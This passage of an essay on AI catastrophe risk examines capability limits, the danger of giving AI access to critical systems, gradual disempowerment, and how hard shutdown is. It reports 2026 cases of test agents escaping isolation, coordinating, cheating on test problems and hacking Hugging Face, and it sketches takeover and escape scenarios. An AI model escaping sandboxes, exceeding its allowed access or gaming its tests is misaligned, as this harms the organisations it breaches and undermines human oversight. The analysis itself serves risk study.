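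Money and education don't guarantee a successful attack. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried to use biological weapons and failed. Hendrycks and colleagues use the cult as an example of a group with limited expertise, but it had trained scientists and a great deal of money.

### An ability that could supply the others

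AI research differs from hacking and biology because an AI good enough at it might be able to create the abilities it lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. An AI that started with only this skill might therefore soon gain others.

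How fast this would go depends on the work that AIs still could not do. Suppose they did 90% of a research project 100 times as fast as people, while people did the remaining 10% at normal speed. The project would take

0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109

of its original time, so it would go about nine times as fast. If the human share fell to 1%, it would go about 50 times as fast. One missing ability could thus hold back an otherwise superhuman research team, and removing it could cause a sudden acceleration.

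### From a catastrophe to overpowering humanity

A single superhuman ability could be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it is harder to find one that would be enough to overpower humanity. If an AI talked governments into a nuclear war, hundreds of millions of people might die, but probably not everyone, and the war would damage the power stations and chip factories the AI depended on.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction between weapons that states might develop with AI. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure would give its owner "subnuclear dominance", but the rival could still launch its nuclear missiles. To gain a "strategic monopoly", a state would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by building a missile defence that could stop any retaliation. They acknowledge that even if a superintelligence designed such a system,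 the speed of construction might depend on the country's existing factories. The country that invents a weapon may also not be the first to use it well, as when Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made the most effective early use of tanks in the Second.

They also describe a "simple path to catastrophe" in which an AI escapes human control, hacks large numbers of humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. After breaking human resistance, it slowly rebuilds the world's infrastructure for itself. This plan requires skill at hacking, biology, operating robots, and running an industrial economy after a collapse. It also requires robots much more agile than those available when they wrote. If any of these were missing, the AI might still kill a great many people, but it could not carry out the whole plan.

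An AI that lacks an ability it needs might buy a service, deceive a contractor or get help from another AI. So finding one thing a system does badly isn't enough to show that it's safe. We would also have to know whether it could find a substitute for the missing ability, and whether anyone would notice it trying.

We would also have to keep checking. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment. In May a newer version of the same model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

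## Danger that comes from access to critical systems

In the Cooling Tower simulation, Mythos Preview had to break in before it could reach the industrial equipment. If the owner of a real plant connected an AI to such equipment, the AI might do great harm without any hacking skill.

### The argument from access

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some systems, such as power grids, payment networks and weapons, can cause mass harm if they operate wrongly.
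2. Software with authority over such a system can cause that harm without being clever.
3. People are giving AI systems this kind of authority.
4. Therefore AI could cause mass harm before any AI is smarter than humans.

Two computer programs illustrate the second premise. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, but it can't hurt anyone because it only produces chess moves. The software that Boeing added to the controls of its 737 MAX airliner was crude by comparison. When a sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led it to push down the noses of two airliners repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people.

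Boeing's program was not AI in the usual sense and had no aims of its own. This supports the argument by showing how little intelligence the second premise requires. But it also limits what the argument can prove, because a program that follows one simple rule can't try to overpower anyone. Even if such a program controlled every nuclear weapon, it could not hunt down the survivors of the war it started or stop them from rebuilding.

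Ordinary business provides good evidence for the third premise. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. At first engineers carried out the AI's recommendations, but two years later Google let it control the cooling directly while engineers supervised. The example comes from *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, that gives one author's view and not MIRI's official position. The essay adds that AI companies now routinely let their models write and run code, often with little human oversight, and that other businesses rush to connect new models to their tools and databases.

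People have been more cautious about the deadliest systems. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The third premise is therefore better supported for office computers and cooling systems than for weapons. Electricity and payment systems fall in between, because a mistake could be disastrous but automation saves money every day.

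### Capability and access compared

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats capability, access, autonomy, persistence and strategic competence as separate dimensions of the risk from an AI that acts by itself. Identical models can pose different risks if one works in an isolated test and the other can send messages and operate tools. However clever a model is, it can't alter a database that it can only read. A model that only produces text may still have some influence, because people may act on what it writes.

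The paper is conceptual, with no experiments or data. Its formula for an AI's potential to act independently lists the five dimensions but doesn't specify how they combine, so it can't be used to calculate how much danger a given amount of access adds. By its own account, the paper also does not show that a moderately capable system could end civilisation. But the basic distinction doesn't depend on the formula, and real or realistic cases of each combination are easy to find.

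| | Little access to critical systems | Much access to critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A spelling checker, whose mistakes hardly matter | Boeing's flight-control software, which followed a simple rule and caused two crashes |
| **High capability** | Stockfish, which can beat any human but only at chess | An imaginary AI that runs a country's power grid and can plan how to stop engineers from taking back control |

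The systems in the right-hand column can both do serious harm, but people have a better chance of stopping the simple one. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, another crew flying the same plane had the same fault. They switched off the motor that the software was using and landed safely. The software did nothing to stop them, but an AI that could plan might have acted before they could switch off the motor.

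Capability also affects access, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not assume that the two are independent. A capable AI may break into computers or persuade someone to let it in, or people may give it access because it is useful. In its essay, MIRI argues that whichever system performs best at the widest range of tasks will immediately be used wherever it can make money or save lives. If so, the first AI able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

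The most capable AI will not necessarily have the most access, at least at first. It plausibly will in office work, but companies that run dangerous equipment often prefer old software whose faults they know. AI companies may also restrict their most capable models more tightly than the rest, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's abilities in cybersecurity.

Access can also make up for weak capability. An AI that has an administrator's password doesn't need to be good at hacking, and one that can search a company's records can answer questions it couldn't answer otherwise. But access to a machine only lets a program do what that machine can do. Boeing's software could never have used its control of an airliner to gain control of an airport. To turn one kind of access into another, an AI has to plan or persuade, so a capable AI could do much more than a crude program with the same starting access.

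### What AI agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It used fewer safeguards than it does for public products, but it had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

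Much of this account comes from OpenAI, whose tests went wrong, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company had still not disclosed everything. But OpenAI gave access to three outsiders, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the event a "multi-day hack".

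One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had expected a few separate escapes. Instead, the investigators found that 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and that 700 of them had worked together against Hugging Face.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system required more. The attack did not improve their scores. The agents were able to break into a technology company even though they had misunderstood their test and sometimes got in one another's way.

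This evidence supports only part of the argument from access. The agents had to obtain most of their access themselves, so their skill mattered a lot. But the harm also depended on what they could reach from where they started. They started on OpenAI's research computers and reached other researchers' data. If similar agents used by a power company began to misbehave, they might reach equipment that could black out a city. The attack doesn't show that they would know how to operate that equipment, though AISI's tests suggest that some models could learn to.

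In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer, which is much less serious than taking control of the agencies behind them.

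None of these agents came close to overpowering anyone, but Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last one we get. It does seem to be a major warning shot, because hundreds of agents did something harmful that no human had told them to do. It's harder to know whether it will be the last, since companies that use AI in more places may also have more small failures to learn from.

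### Handing over control

An AI doesn't need to break into critical systems if people give it access. *Takeover Not Required* mainly argues that superintelligent systems will probably end up controlling important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act. It says, "Humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically," and predicts that they will probably miss the short period when they could take back control.

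The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms that use equally good AIs to choose trades. One employs a team to study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm will make far more money, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Other firms will have to copy it or lose business.

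This conclusion depends on the AI being reliable enough that checking its work costs more than its mistakes do. Trading fits this condition well because one bad trade among thousands hardly matters. A company that runs a chemical plant would gain much less from acting quickly and could lose everything through one mistake. So we should expect people to hand over control sooner in some industries than in others, unless the AI becomes so reliable that checking it seems pointless everywhere.

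Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea from firms to whole societies. They make six claims, which amount to the following argument:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems also need human labour and thought.
2. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
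3. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
4. A failure in one system can make the others worse, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
5. People could eventually lose the ability to influence events or command resources, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The argument doesn't require AIs to seek power or cooperate with one another. People might lose influence through ordinary economic changes, for example. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Businesses serve ordinary people largely because those people have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If nobody needed their work, people could still live on investments or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay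 comfortable but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Governments could drift in a similar way. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on them for taxes, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. If machines also replaced soldiers and police officers, a government could ignore the public without worrying that its own forces would refuse an order.

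Government payments would solve the problem of income, but citizens who used to support the state through their taxes would now depend on it for their living. The state would have more power over them just when it needed them less. This is one of the strongest points in *Gradual Disempowerment* because it shows that a policy designed to help people could reduce their influence.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". In financial markets, for example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses.

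Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into weapons against power grids, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but this one has already lost much of its money, trust and ability to act together. The example shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely that is or why the survivors could never rebuild.

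These three accounts require different levels of ability. *Takeover Not Required* is about superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role. That is a high standard, but an AI that was much cheaper than people could meet it without being smarter than them. A company might replace a good accountant with a slightly worse program that cost a hundredth as much. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires even less ability, since many of its harms come from people misusing AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the AIs' competence as "variable".

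The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas history is full of organised resistance and sudden reversals. People may also react to what they expect AI to do before it does it, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

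This is a good criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is about whether people would take back decisions they had handed over. Suppose people start out making every decision, then each year hand over 10% of those they still make and take back 5% of those they have handed over. The human share will settle at one third, because 10% of one third equals 5% of two thirds. If people never took anything back, their share would fall to about 12% after twenty years and keep falling.

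Suppose that people become less able to take decisions back as they lose influence. When they make half the decisions, they can take back only 2.5% of the rest each year, and when they make a tenth, only 0.5%. Their share then falls towards zero even though they never stop resisting. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why resistance alone doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence. They would have to resist while they still had enough money, votes and practical knowledge to succeed.

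### Limiting access and taking it back

The most direct reply to the argument from access is that people can limit what they connect to an AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They can also withdraw authority they have already given it. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and controlling access to its models' files more tightly.

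Critical systems also have physical safeguards that software can't override. In the 1980s, hospitals used a radiation machine called the Therac-25, which relied on software to prevent overdoses. An earlier model had similar software faults, but they did little harm because separate hardware cut off the beam. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25. At least six patients received massive overdoses, and several died. The case shows how well a simple physical safeguard can work, and that engineers may remove it once they trust the software.

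Human operators provide another check. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The error killed nobody because the system could not launch weapons itself.

Petrov had some time to think about a single alarm. An operator who had to approve 10,000 actions a day, at five seconds each, would need almost 14 hours and would probably start approving them without looking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that reviewers need enough information, competence and time, and must be able in practice to refuse. Without these conditions, putting a person in charge of an automated system does not help much.

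People have contained every failure of this kind so far, but containing the July attack took more than a week. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled the first security problem in July did not realise how serious this was. The agents were trying to solve test problems, not to keep control of anything, so we can learn little from the attack about how hard it would be to stop agents that were determined to stay.

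OpenAI could stop its tests easily because the model mainly responsible was for internal research, so no customers relied on it. Withdrawing a system that people use every day is harder. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. Airlines lost a lot of money, but they had other planes to fly. If every airliner had used the same software, regulators would have had to choose between accepting a known danger and halting air travel.

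An organisation that depends on a system may be unable to switch it off, even with the legal right and the physical means to do so, because it has no other way to do the work. MIRI's essay gives an example from 1931, when the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics said that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars. President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. From this and similar reasoning, the essay concludes that people who say "we can just shut it down" are relying on an option that does not really exist.

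That goes too far. A tribute to an inventor is a weak reason to cut off the power, as the essay admits, and people put up with much more disruption when they are frightened. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and workplaces for months to slow the spread of Covid-19. But people were already dying by then, and governments still disagreed about how much to close. It might be much harder to reach agreement about an AI that had not yet hurt anyone and that many people found useful.

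Dependence also means that people would need stronger evidence of danger to justify switching an AI off. In the essay's example, a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, so switching the AI off for four weeks would lead to 400 more deaths. If the AI might otherwise cause a catastrophe that killed ten million people, then on a simple count of lives the shutdown would be justified even if the chance of catastrophe were only 1 in 25,000. But if 10,000 hospitals depended on the same AI, the shutdown would lead to four million more deaths, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 40% to justify it. By the time anyone had evidence that strong, it might be too late to act.

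Hospitals could reduce the number of extra deaths from a shutdown by keeping a separate backup system and training staff to work without the AI. Even a backup that prevented half of those deaths would halve the certainty needed for a shutdown. But training takes time away from patients, and a hospital might go years without needing the backup. Managers who wanted to save money would be tempted to drop it, and few patients would notice.
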